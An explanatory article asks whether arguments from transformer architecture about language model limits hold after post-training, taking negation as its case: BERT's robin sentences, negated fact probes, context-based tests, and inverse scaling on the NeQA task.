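# Do arguments from architecture about the limits of language models survive post-training?

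## What is an argument from architecture, and what does post-training change?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its architecture is the fixed part of its design, including the number of layers, how information passes between words, and the form of its inputs and outputs. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. An argument from architecture infers a limit on what models will do from the fixed design they share.

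Such arguments are older than language models. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack the internal structure that systematic thought needs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) follows that debate up to GPT-4. More recently, people have often started from a mistake that a language model makes, traced it to the model's design, and concluded that later models will make it too. Many of the models they discussed had gone through only the first stage of training, while most models that the public uses have gone through several more.

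### From text to prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3's keeps 940 whole but splits 941 into 9 and 41. Millière and Buckner think this inconsistency explains much of why language models can struggle with long sums, and their explanation is already a small argument from design.

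Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually 10 to 100 (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). Almost all large language models use the transformer, a 2017 design whose layers have two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, the network scores how relevant the other tokens are and mixes in their information in proportion, so "river" can determine which sense of "bank" applies. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own scores. The second part, a feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary.

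A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction. The network has a fixed number of layers, so every forward pass has the same number of sequential steps, however hard the question is. To produce a sentence, software picks a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

In the unfinished sentence "A robin is not a ___", the word "not" is one token among several. It affects the prediction only to the extent that attention carries its information to the position where the network fills the blank.

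The weights start out random. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the network makes predictions on a huge body of text, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. Google's BERT (2018) learned by masked-word prediction, which means predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. The GPT models learn by next-token prediction, using only the preceding text. Either way, the result is a base model, which has learned to continue or complete documents.

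Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a base model and a post-trained model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then went on to the governor of Florida and fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, also answered with Bush's name, added his dates in office, and stopped.

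### The stages of post-training

Post-training is all training after pretraining that changes the weights. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but uses text that pairs instructions with good responses. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and built a set of about 13,000 prompts with answers for the model to imitate (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

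Their next step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then generates replies, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to raise the average of

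r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, π the model in training and π₀ the same model before this stage. The second term penalizes π for diverging from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the problem above, in which the ideal π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Rearranging this equation gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, which can then replace the reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the strongest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The equation also matters for arguments about limits because it multiplies the earlier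 model's probabilities, so a reply that was extremely unlikely under that model needs a very large reward to become likely.

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, so they do not need human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from a base model to this training, without instruction tuning, and was rewarded only for correct answers and correct format (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026).

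None of these methods has to change the architecture, and InstructGPT has the same one as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. In their best-known result, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but those models differed in size as well as training.

The Allen Institute for AI has published a whole pipeline of this kind, with the data and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes taking a 32-billion-parameter transformer through pre-training, instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The base model scored 43.8 on a set of competition mathematics problems and the final reasoning model scored 96.2, but the test set-ups differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of what post-training did. The team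 also put instruction data and worked reasoning into the last part of base training to prepare the model for post-training, so a "base model" of 2025 is less raw than BERT was.

Post-training used to take very little computation compared with pre-training. By Türkoğlu's figures, post-training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3. Lambert puts the share at about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and expects it to keep growing.

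### Five explanations for one wrong answer

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT on a set of items that included "A robin is not a ___", and the model gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" as the last word. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) names three things that shape the problem a language model has to solve: the training task, the training distribution and the architecture. Any of these could lead to a wrong answer, and so could the way the researcher asked the question or the test itself.

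If the architecture causes the error, the network has no adequate way to let "not" reverse the link between "robin" and "bird", and every model with that architecture will keep making the error however it is trained.

The training objective offers a different explanation. Masked-word prediction rewards a good guess at the missing word, even if it makes the sentence false. "Robin" is a much stronger clue to the missing noun than "not" is. The same network might treat "not" differently if it were trained with a penalty for false statements.

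The failure may instead come from the data. People rarely write that a robin is not a tree, so a model sees few sentences that would teach it the pattern. Ettinger attributed BERT's failure to the training objective and the data, not to the transformer.

The way a model is questioned can also matter a good deal, even when its weights stay the same. To find out what a model has learned about robins, a researcher can compare the probabilities of two words in a blank, ask the model outright whether a robin is a tree, or show it a few solved examples first. Türkoğlu reports that GPT-3's accuracy on a set of trivia questions went from 64.3% to 71.2% when the prompt included examples.

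Finally, the test may be a poor one, because thousands of nouns would make "A robin is not a ___" true and nothing in the sentence favours "tree" over "teapot". Ettinger called such contexts "highly unconstraining". *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT* (2020) objects that items like these may not reliably show whether BERT can draw logical conclusions from a negation.

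More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and researchers do mistake one for another. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a failure as a result of how next-token training works "and not of the Transformer architecture", which some earlier critics had blamed. Whether post-training can fix a failure depends on its cause. Post-training introduces a new objective and new data, and it changes the kind of question the model can handle, but it cannot fix a bad test and does not change the architecture.

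### The chain from design to behaviour

Anyone making an argument from architecture has to answer five questions to connect the design of a network to the behaviour of a product.

| Link | Question | Can post-training alter the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | Could some setting of the weights compute the right output? | No |
| Learnability | Does training find such a setting? | Yes, through new data, a new objective and a better starting point |
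| Base model | Does the ability show when someone prompts the model before post-training? | No, this is the starting point |
| Post-trained model | Does the model do the task after all its training? | Yes, for better or worse |
| Deployed system | Does the product do the task, with reasoning text and tools? | In part; developers can also change the system without training |

Mathematical proof is best suited to questions of expressivity. A proof that no setting of the weights can compute some function holds for every model of that design, under the conditions of the proof. Those conditions matter a great deal. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) concludes that what a transformer can do depends critically on depth, width, numerical precision, the encoding of word positions and input length, and it calls the step from such results to real trained models "a central challenge".

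Learnability is narrower, because training may miss a good setting of the weights even when one exists. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) makes this point about functions as simple as a majority vote, which ideal weights can compute but gradient descent may never learn. The standard hard case is parity, which means whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. (Working out whether a series of "not"s cancels out is the same problem.) Changing any single symbol changes the parity, but a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs for which no single change affects the output. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) uses this mismatch to prove that transformers cannot learn parity on long enough inputs.

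That proof concerns networks that start from random weights. Post-training starts from weights that already encode a great deal, and it can provide a different kind of training signal. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites work in which multi-step tasks that are otherwise unlearnable become learnable when the training text spells out each step. So an architecture that fails to learn a task in one training set-up may still learn it in another.

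A base model's failure is even weaker evidence, because it may reflect the prompt and because people will use a different, post-trained model. Post-training changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the common picture of it as a removable filter on top of an unchanged core. Some post-training lets the model reach useful behaviour that it could hardly reach before, and some improves behaviour already within reach. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to classify methods in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. Post-training can also make a model worse at some tasks. InstructGPT at first scored below GPT-3 on several standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing pre-training text back into the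 training.

The last link can change without any training. Türkoğlu describes an experiment in which worked examples in the prompt led Google's PaLM model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The model runs another forward pass for each new token, with everything written so far as input, so a limit on a single pass does not necessarily apply to many passes in a row. Tools can also raise scores. A system that connected a language model to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin writes that this changes the system without changing the predictor.

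An argument from architecture could succeed by proving that no weights can do the task and then showing that neither written reasoning nor tools can get around that limit. It could also succeed by showing that training fails to find the right weights under every realistic objective and data set, though this is harder. Describing the mechanism in modest terms is not enough. Millière and Buckner call relying on such a description the "Redescription Fallacy". A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, and it can still produce harmony. Likewise, saying that a model "only predicts the next word" doesn't establish a limit unless someone also shows that a next-word predictor cannot do the task.

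### Four fates of a predicted limit

Once developers have post-trained and deployed models of the same design, a predicted limit can turn out in one of four ways.

- It disappears. The models no longer make the characteristic error, either on the original kind of question or on harder versions of it.
- It shrinks. They still make the error on the original kind of question, but less often.
- It moves to harder cases. They get the original questions right, and the error returns when sentences grow longer, more deeply nested or less familiar.
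- It persists until the architecture is changed. No amount of training removes it, and a redesign does.

Only a limit that persists after post-training fully supports the argument. A limit that moves may be a real ceiling that is higher than the first tests suggested, or it may reflect where the training data's coverage ended. Telling the two apart requires going back to the links above.

BERT and a 2026 chatbot differ in size, data, objective and many design details, as well as in post-training. If the chatbot completes the robin sentence correctly, any of these differences could be the reason. To attribute the improvement to post-training, a researcher has to compare a base model with the post-trained version of the same model, using the same questions and giving the base model a fair prompt.

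## Why did early language models seem unable to handle negation?

The belief that language models ignore the word "not" rests largely on two studies from 2019. Ettinger tested BERT on a few dozen short sentences, and Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT and two other models on more than 40,000. Adding "not" to most of these sentences did little to change the models' predictions.

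### BERT and the robin

Ettinger took her sentences from a 1983 experiment on human brain responses. It paired 18 subject nouns, such as "robin", "daisy" and "hammer", with nine categories to make 72 items, four for each noun. The four for "robin" are "A robin is a bird", "A robin is a tree", "A robin is not a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". For each unfinished sentence, she compared the probabilities of the true and false endings in two versions of BERT, one with 110 million weights and one with 340 million.

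She then added 64 items from a later brain study. Some of its sentences were ones a person might well say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", with "easy" and "difficult" as the endings. Others were less natural, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very ___", with "good" and "bad". The table shows the share of sentences in which BERT gave the true ending the higher probability.

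| Sentences | BERT-base, affirmative | BERT-base, negative | BERT-large, affirmative | BERT-large, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ("A robin is…") | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Natural | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Less natural | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

BERT's score of 0% on the negative sentences, which is worse than guessing, follows from its 100% on the affirmative ones. Inserting "not" swaps which ending is true, so a model that ignored "not" and scored x% on the affirmative sentences would score (100 − x)% on the negative ones. BERT got every negative sentence wrong because it knew the category of all 18 nouns, and a model that knew fewer categories would have scored higher on those sentences without handling negation any better.

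Other models scored higher than BERT on the negatives, but they may have ignored "not" too. *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) ran the same items on 22 transformers. Only the two BERTs and a compressed copy of BERT scored 0% on the simple negatives, and the rest scored between 11% and 39%. But each model's affirmative and negative scores add up to between 83 and 111, close to the 100 expected of a model that ignores "not". Lialin and colleagues warned that the higher scores could mislead. One model that scored 27.8% on the negatives predicted "vegetable" for both "An ant is a ___" and "An ant is not a ___".

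On the natural sentences, by contrast, BERT-large's two scores add up to 175, which is possible only if "not" reversed the order of the two endings, in the right direction, for at least three quarters of the sentences. The scores move in steps of 12.5 points, so each seems to rest on only eight sentences, and 87.5% means seven out of eight. Still, "not" reversed the predictions of the same network, with the same weights, in one kind of sentence and not in another. If the architecture made this impossible, the network should have failed on both kinds.

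Ettinger thought the difference more likely came from how common statements of this type are in the training text than from naturalness itself. BERT may have learned stock phrases like "isn't very easy" without learning anything general about "not". Her result therefore shows that the 0% is specific to a kind of sentence that people hardly ever write, but it doesn't show that BERT understood negation.

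This kind of sentence also briefly misleads people. The N400 is an electrical response in the brain, about 400 milliseconds after a word, that is stronger when the word is unexpected. *Dogs Cannot Bark* recounts that in the 1983 experiment it was stronger for "tree" than for "bird" after "A robin is not a", so people's first expectations also followed association rather than logic. *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality* reviews research finding that the N400 does reflect the negation when the context makes a negated sentence plausible. Ettinger chose her items because they show the gap between quick expectation and considered judgment.

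Eighteen sentence pairs is also a very small sample. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) extended the simple set to 770 pairs made from a template and 750 written by GPT-3. Adding "not" changed BERT-base's top prediction 16.7% of the time on the original pairs, and 53.5% and 35.9% of the time on the two new sets. BERT therefore did respond to "not", but a changed answer can still be wrong, so these figures don't show that it used the word correctly.

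### Forty thousand negated facts

Kassner and Schütze started from LAMA, a collection of facts written as sentences with a blank, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ___". They inserted a negation by hand into each question or sentence template, which produced 42,867 negated sentences. Then they measured how often each model's top word stayed the same between the original and the negated version, and the rank correlation between the two sets of predictions, which is 1 if the model puts all the candidate words in the same order both times. They assumed that the right answers to the two versions should not overlap, so high values on either measure are bad.

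| Facts | Transformer-XL | ELMo (larger version) | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, such as capitals (937) | 0.90; 89% | 0.93; 57% | 0.47; 23% |
| Many subjects share an answer (20,006) | 0.91; 47% | 0.96; 89% | 0.85; 45% |
| Many-to-many (13,096) | 0.92; 44% | 0.96; 81% | 0.89; 54% |
| Common sense (2,996) | 0.91; 32% | 0.96; 54% | 0.89; 31% |
| Reworded questions (305) | 0.92; 47% | 0.96; 53% | 0.87; 42% |

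*Rank correlation, then overlap in the top prediction.*

BERT-large completed "Birds cannot ___" with "fly" and "Platonism is not named after ___" with "Plato", and it gave each word a higher probability than in the same sentence without "not". It completed some negated sentences correctly, such as "Lexus is not owned by ___", for which its top three words were Ferrari, Fiat and BMW.

The middle column matters most for arguments from architecture. Transformer-XL and BERT are transformers, but ELMo is a recurrent network with no attention layers. It reads a sentence one word at a time, carrying a running summary forward. Both versions of ELMo that Kassner and Schütze tested had higher correlations than every transformer on every group of facts. On overlap they were worse than all the transformers for most groups, though not for one-to-one facts or for people's dates and places of birth. So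 a model could have this failure without attention. ELMo and the transformers had all learned by predicting words in ordinary text, so the training objective and data are more likely causes. An architectural explanation would have to cover both designs.

Repeating an answer is not always an error, however. If a model wrongly completes "X was born in ___" with "Paris", then repeating "Paris" in "X was not born in ___" makes a true sentence. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, instead measured the error rate of the top prediction on the negated sentences. For BERT-base, it averaged about 9% over the four sources of facts. That low rate overstates how well BERT handled negation, because BERT completed the original, affirmative sentences correctly only about 17% of the time. A model that doesn't know a fact will seldom complete the negated sentence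 with the answer that makes it false.

### Giving the sentence a context

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, objected that the test sentences were given without context. Someone might reasonably say "Birds cannot fly" about ostriches, or include it among the options in a multiple-choice exam. It may well be more common than "Birds cannot breastfeed", even though only the second is zoologically true. People reading "Birds cannot ___" imagine a default setting, something like a primary-school biology lesson, and look for an ending that would be true there. On this view, the models failed to work out the setting, and the tests never properly measured their grasp of negation.

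So they put the setting into the text: "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___." Here "sail" is wrong whatever one believes about architects. To make the model more likely to give the wrong answer, they took the verbs from each model's predictions about what a person with that name and job would like to do.

Most of the models now repeated the verb far less often after a negated first sentence than after an affirmative one. The best was a RoBERTa-large that Gubelmann and Handschuh had trained further on 315,000 sentences from Wikipedia. RoBERTa-large is very similar to BERT but was originally trained on about ten times as much text. The further-trained model repeated the verb about 8% of the time after a negated sentence and 52% of the time after an affirmative one. But association still mattered. A BERT-large with the same extra training made the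 error in almost 40% of cases when the verb was its top prediction for that person, and in about 2% when the verb was far down its list of predictions.

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of this work and found that it had overstated the models' ability to handle negation. The affirmative and negative versions differed in more than the negation, and adding a word or two could change the results greatly. BERT-large repeated the forbidden verb 3% of the time when the second sentence began "She likes to", and 96% of the time when it began "She really does like to".

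A stricter test used sentence pairs like "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." For each model, the researchers kept only the cases in which it repeated the verb, so repetition started at 100%. They then negated one of the two sentences, which should have reduced repetition to almost nothing. In BERT-base it fell by less than 4 points. In BERT-large it fell by 45 points when they negated the second sentence, but by 43 when they inserted "very" instead of a negation, so the model was probably reacting to any change in the sentence.

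Only RoBERTa-large came close to passing. Its repetition of the verb fell by 83 points when the first sentence was negated and by 65 when the second was, compared with 26 for "very". It still gave the verb that the negation ruled out as its top answer in 17% and 35% of cases, respectively. When both sentences were negative, which makes the verb a natural answer again, it dropped the verb 44% of the time. Gubelmann and Handschuh were right that models show a sensitivity to negation in context that tests on isolated sentences miss, but in 2022 it was too strong to conclude that most models are sensitive.

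### A small world with plenty of negation

Kassner and Schütze also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating a cause. They trained a BERT-base model from scratch on an artificial language in which negative sentences were as common as positive ones. The language had 20 adjectives, in ten pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad", and 200 subjects, in ten groups of 20 whose members all had the same properties. If a subject x was good, "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true.

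For 70% of the subjects, the training text included every true sentence, positive and negative. For the other 30%, it included only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, and Kassner and Schütze tested the model on the missing ones. A model that had learned how "not" relates to opposites could infer "x is not bad" from "x is good", even for a subject it had never seen in a negative sentence. It could also have used what it had learned about the other members of the group.

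After pre-training, the model filled the blank correctly in about 90% of the sentences it had seen, both positive and negative. It failed to generalise to unseen sentences, where its accuracy was 20%, though the paper's appendix gives around 50%. Since half the adjectives are true of any subject, 50% would mean that the model was guessing. The lower figure would mean that it was systematically choosing wrong words, perhaps by copying "good" from "x is good" into "x is not ___".

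They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a specific task) to classify whole sentences as true or false. The false sentences were true ones with a "not" added or removed. The model's accuracy on unseen sentences was 100%.

Only the training and the form of the question had changed, not the transformer. This is strong evidence that the architecture could represent what "not" does, at least in a closed world of 20 adjectives, each with exactly one opposite. It is weaker evidence about English, where "not good" does not always mean "bad".

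Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, got a similar result with English sentences. They tested whether models knew that negation reverses inferences. Holding flowers implies holding plants, so *not* holding plants implies *not* holding flowers. A BERT trained on a standard set of inference problems got 94.4% of examples right without negation and 2.2% with it, where guessing would give 50%. After fine-tuning on some negated examples, it got 90% right on negated examples with word pairs it had not seen in fine-tuning. A recurrent network improved from 37.9% to 93.5%. As before, both designs failed at first, and more training removed most of the failure.

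Kassner and Schütze nevertheless ended their paper by saying that "further architectural innovations in deep learning seem necessary". They had in mind sentences that a network represents in almost the same way but that differ in truth, such as "Newton was born in 1641" and "Newton was born in 1642". Adding "not" to a sentence creates the same difficulty. Their results leave open whether a different architecture would learn such distinctions from plain text, without labels marking sentences as true or false. But their own artificial language did not require a new architecture, because the old one mastered it when trained with such labels.

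### What could explain the failure?

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT was matching its input to similar sentences. The sentence most like "A robin is not a ___" is "A robin is a ___", and the word that correctly completes the second makes the first false. Their best evidence came from a test without negation. They took facts that BERT-large had completed correctly and put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", to which BERT answered "talk". In the largest group of facts, a plausible wrong word made BERT miss 60% of the answers it had previously got right, and a random word made it miss 22%. With 20 filler sentences like "Good to know" between the plausible word and the fact, it still missed 41%. People would ignore the extra word, so BERT does seem to have relied heavily on loose association, but this doesn't explain why training produced a model that did so.

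Ettinger attributed the failure to the training objective. Language models "will simply leverage the most reliable cues" to predict words, she wrote, and negation often makes the next word harder to predict. Even a perfect predictor of human text could fail her test. People so rarely write that a robin is not a tree that "A robin is not a bird" might appear more often, say in a story about a confused child, and a perfect predictor would then give "bird" the higher probability. In Quanta Magazine's 2023 article *Chatbots Don’t Know What Stuff Isn’t*, Ettinger suspected that mastering negation would take a fundamental shift away from predicting words.

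If the training objective causes the failure, changing it should help even when the architecture stays the same. Hosseini and colleagues tested this with BERT-base. They automatically negated sentences from Wikipedia and trained the model on pairs such as "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___". They penalised the word that would contradict the first sentence by adding −log(1 − p) to the loss, where p is the probability of that word. The average error on negated facts fell from 9% to 4%, with no real change on the original facts. A comparison model given extra training without the penalty had an error of 8% on negated facts. Adding the penalty also meant adding negated sentences to the training data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

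The data explanation is that BERT had seen too little negation to learn from. As an example, Kassner told Quanta Magazine that someone who states their date of birth would never list the days on which they were not born, because the date already excludes them. This explanation fits Ettinger's results well, since BERT succeeded on the kind of negative sentence that people do write. Kassner and Schütze also favoured it, but their artificial language had as many negative sentences as positive ones, and the model still didn't generalise.

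Geiger and colleagues found something similar when they added about 18,000 examples with a negation in both sentences to training data that had only 38. The results barely changed. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples in which negation reversed the answer worked far better. So the amount of negation in the training data seems to matter less than whether the model has to use it to get the answer right. This may also partly explain why larger models, trained on more text, at first did worse on some negated questions.

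The remaining possible explanation is the architecture. One could argue that attention weights words by relevance, and "robin" is a better clue to the missing noun than "not", so training will tend to give "robin" more influence. "Not" also has to reverse the effect of another word, which it can't do just by adding information of its own, so some later layer must combine the two. Gubelmann and Handschuh cite a study that examined BERT's attention heads and found none dedicated to negation.

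The lack of an attention head specialized for negation is weak evidence, because several general-purpose heads could process it together. Other studies cited by Kletz and colleagues found traces of negation in the network's vectors for the negated verb and for its subject and object. Information about the word "not" was therefore reaching other positions in the sentence, although a network can contain information that its predictions hardly use. The explanation based on attention also doesn't cover ELMo, which has no attention and did no better. Nor does it explain why RoBERTa-large was the only model that came close to passing the strictest of these tests, since its architecture and objective are nearly the same as BERT-large's. RoBERTa's developers changed the amount of text and various details of the training.

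## Why did larger models at first do worse on negated questions?

RoBERTa-large's better results with "not" gave some reason to expect that negation errors would fade as developers trained larger models on more text. In 2022, researchers found some negated questions on which larger models made more errors, a pattern known as inverse scaling. By the next year, researchers had also found U-shaped curves on the same kind of question, where accuracy fell as models got larger and then rose again.

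### Asking for the wrong answer

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, used nine standard data sets covering common-sense reasoning, sentence completion and factual questions. For each, they wrote one instruction asking for the correct answer or a natural ending, and another asking for an incorrect answer or an unnatural ending. They called the second kind "negated prompts", although it used words like "incorrect" rather than "not". They tested both instructions on 300 items per data set, using GPT-3 and OPT base models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters.

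As the models grew, their accuracy rose under the original instructions and fell under the negated ones, and the average of the two stayed near 50% on all nine tasks. This is the pattern we would expect from a model that ignores the negation, and BERT's scores on the robin sentences showed it too.

Post-training helped only a little. Larger versions of InstructGPT and T0, two families of instruction-tuned models, also did worse on the negated prompts. Jang and colleagues tested three 13-year-olds on a sample from three of the tasks. Even with the best method for improving them, the models scored 31.3 points lower than the children on average.

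Fine-tuning small OPT models on negated prompts raised their scores on those prompts but lowered their scores on the original prompts, and the average stayed at about 50%. This isn't surprising if the fine-tuning examples were all negated, since a model could then learn to pick the wrong answer regardless of the instruction.

Jang and colleagues conjectured that pre-training text favours the positive version of a prompt. A larger model fits that text more closely, so it might treat a rare negating word as something like a grammatical error and continue as if it were absent. They did not test this conjecture. They thought it infeasible in practice to balance positive and negative text in pre-training, so they expected the problem to be hard to solve.

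### NeQA and the Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest in 2022 for tasks on which larger models do worse. In the call for entries, *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*, the organisers wrote that more examples of such tasks would point to important issues with large pre-trained models "that won't go away with scale". They received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11.

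One winner, NeQA, consisted of existing multiple-choice questions negated by inserting "not" after "is". One example is "A beagle is not a type of ___", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. The contest version had 300 questions, and people who checked a sample agreed with 98% of the intended answers.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reported that small models scored about 50% on negated questions, the same as guessing. In many model series, accuracy dropped below 50% once pre-training had taken more than about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly what OpenAI used for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. This happened with GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all of Anthropic's models.

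The results for post-trained models were mixed. In one GPT-3 series, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on model-written text that people rated highly, performance fell and then rose as model size increased. Anthropic's RLHF models fell below chance, just as its base models did. But McKenzie and colleagues noted that they had not put the questions into the dialogue format Anthropic used in training, which might have affected the results.

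They also tested Anthropic's base models at 15 points during pre-training. At every model size, accuracy on NeQA fell as training went on. Since training doesn't change the architecture, the fall must have come from something the models were learning.

The larger models must have had the capacity to do as well as the smaller ones. In principle, a larger transformer can compute anything that a smaller one of the same design can, because training could leave the extra parts unused. A score well below 50% on two-choice questions also shows that a model has information about the right answer but uses it to choose the wrong one.

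Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM on the eleven winning tasks. Its largest version had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. On six of the tasks, PaLM's performance now followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising with size. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and performance on the remaining one improved with size throughout.

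NeQA was among the six, but its recovery was weak. From smallest to largest, the four PaLM models scored 43.7%, 46.3%, 29.0% and 40.0%. The largest still did worse than chance and, as McKenzie and colleagues pointed out, worse than the smallest.

The U shape also depended on a single model's score. In an earlier version of the paper, Wei accidentally swapped the 62-billion-parameter model's scores on NeQA and another task. With the wrong score, 44.8% instead of 29.0%, the NeQA curve falls steadily from the second model to the last. The corrected dip and rise are probably real, since random error on 300 questions is only about three points per score, but four models are very few for judging the shape of a curve.

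### Two skills that improve at different rates

McKenzie and colleagues attributed the fall in accuracy to a distractor task, an easier task that a model can do instead of the intended one. In NeQA, the distractor is to answer the question as if "not" were missing. The smallest models can do neither task, so they guess. Larger models learn to associate beagles with dogs and confidently choose "dog" despite the "not". If still larger models learn to account for "not", accuracy should rise again.

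Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, who included NeQA's creators, measured the two skills separately in *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023). As models grew, accuracy on the original questions rose roughly in a straight line, while the ability to tell a negated sentence from the original stayed near chance and then rose steeply.

A simple model illustrates how these two trends could combine. Let *a* be a language model's accuracy on the original two-choice question and *s* the probability that it registers the negation. If it does, it reverses its original choice, and it is right whenever that choice was right, which has probability *a*. If it doesn't, it sticks with its original choice and is right only when that choice was wrong, which has probability 1 − *a*. Its accuracy on the negated question is therefore

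*sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*).

Suppose that *a* rises from 0.6 to 0.9 as models grow. If *s* stays at 0.2, accuracy on the negated questions falls from 0.44 to 0.26. If *s* stays at 0.9, accuracy rises from 0.58 to 0.82. The formula equals ½ + 2(*s* − ½)(*a* − ½), so knowing more about beagles lowers the score when *s* is below ½ and raises it when *s* is above ½. Accuracy follows a U-shaped curve if *s* stays low while *a* climbs and *s* then jumps.

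Accuracy on negated questions can fall even while a model gets better at detecting negation. If *a* rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and *s* from 0.2 to 0.35, that accuracy drops from 0.44 to 0.38.

The same formula accounts for the results of Jang and colleagues. A model's average accuracy across the original and negated versions is ½ + *s*(*a* − ½), so when *s* is zero the average is 50%, however good the model is at the original task.

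### How well the explanation fits

Zhang and colleagues expanded NeQA to 1,718 questions, many of them from Kassner and Schütze's negated facts, but ran their scaling experiments on only 100. They drew these from 944 questions whose original versions larger models clearly answered better than smaller ones. This selection made the trends easier to see, but it also means the size of the fall doesn't apply to negated questions in general. As the formula predicts, in the two groups of facts where GPT-3 improved little with size on the original questions, it also didn't decline strongly on the negated ones.

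Some of the 100 questions are very odd. For example, the options for "Organisms cannot ___" are "teatro" and "die", and the intended answer is "teatro". A model trained to predict text would tend to avoid that answer whether or not it understands "cannot". But Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct option with more and less plausible alternatives, and the trends hardly changed.

They tested GPT-3 and several models that OpenAI had trained further. Solving the formula for *s* gives a rough estimate of how often each model took the negation into account.

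| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Implied *s* | Telling sentence from negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 76% | 33% | 0.17 | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | 88% | 31% | 0.25 | 51% |
| text-davinci-002 | 94% | 56% | 0.57 | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | 95% | 71% | 0.73 | 99% |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which the model was given a sentence and its negation and had to classify them as the same or different. Zhang and colleagues used this score as their measure of how well a model recognizes negation. Guessing would score about 50%, so they converted a score *t* into *s* = (*t* − 0.5)/0.5. With those values of *s*, the formula predicts 85% on the negated questions for text-davinci-002 and 93% for text-davinci-003, far above the actual scores of 56% and 71%.

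So the formula gets the direction of the trend right but not the numbers, and Zhang and colleagues did not intend it to predict exact performance. The gap may be partly because the separate test was too easy. The right answer seems to have been "different" every time, so a model could get it from the difference in wording alone, without using the meaning of "not". When the prompt began by stating that negated sentences are different from original sentences, text-davinci-001's score rose from 51% to 94%, but that increase is weak evidence that it understood negation.

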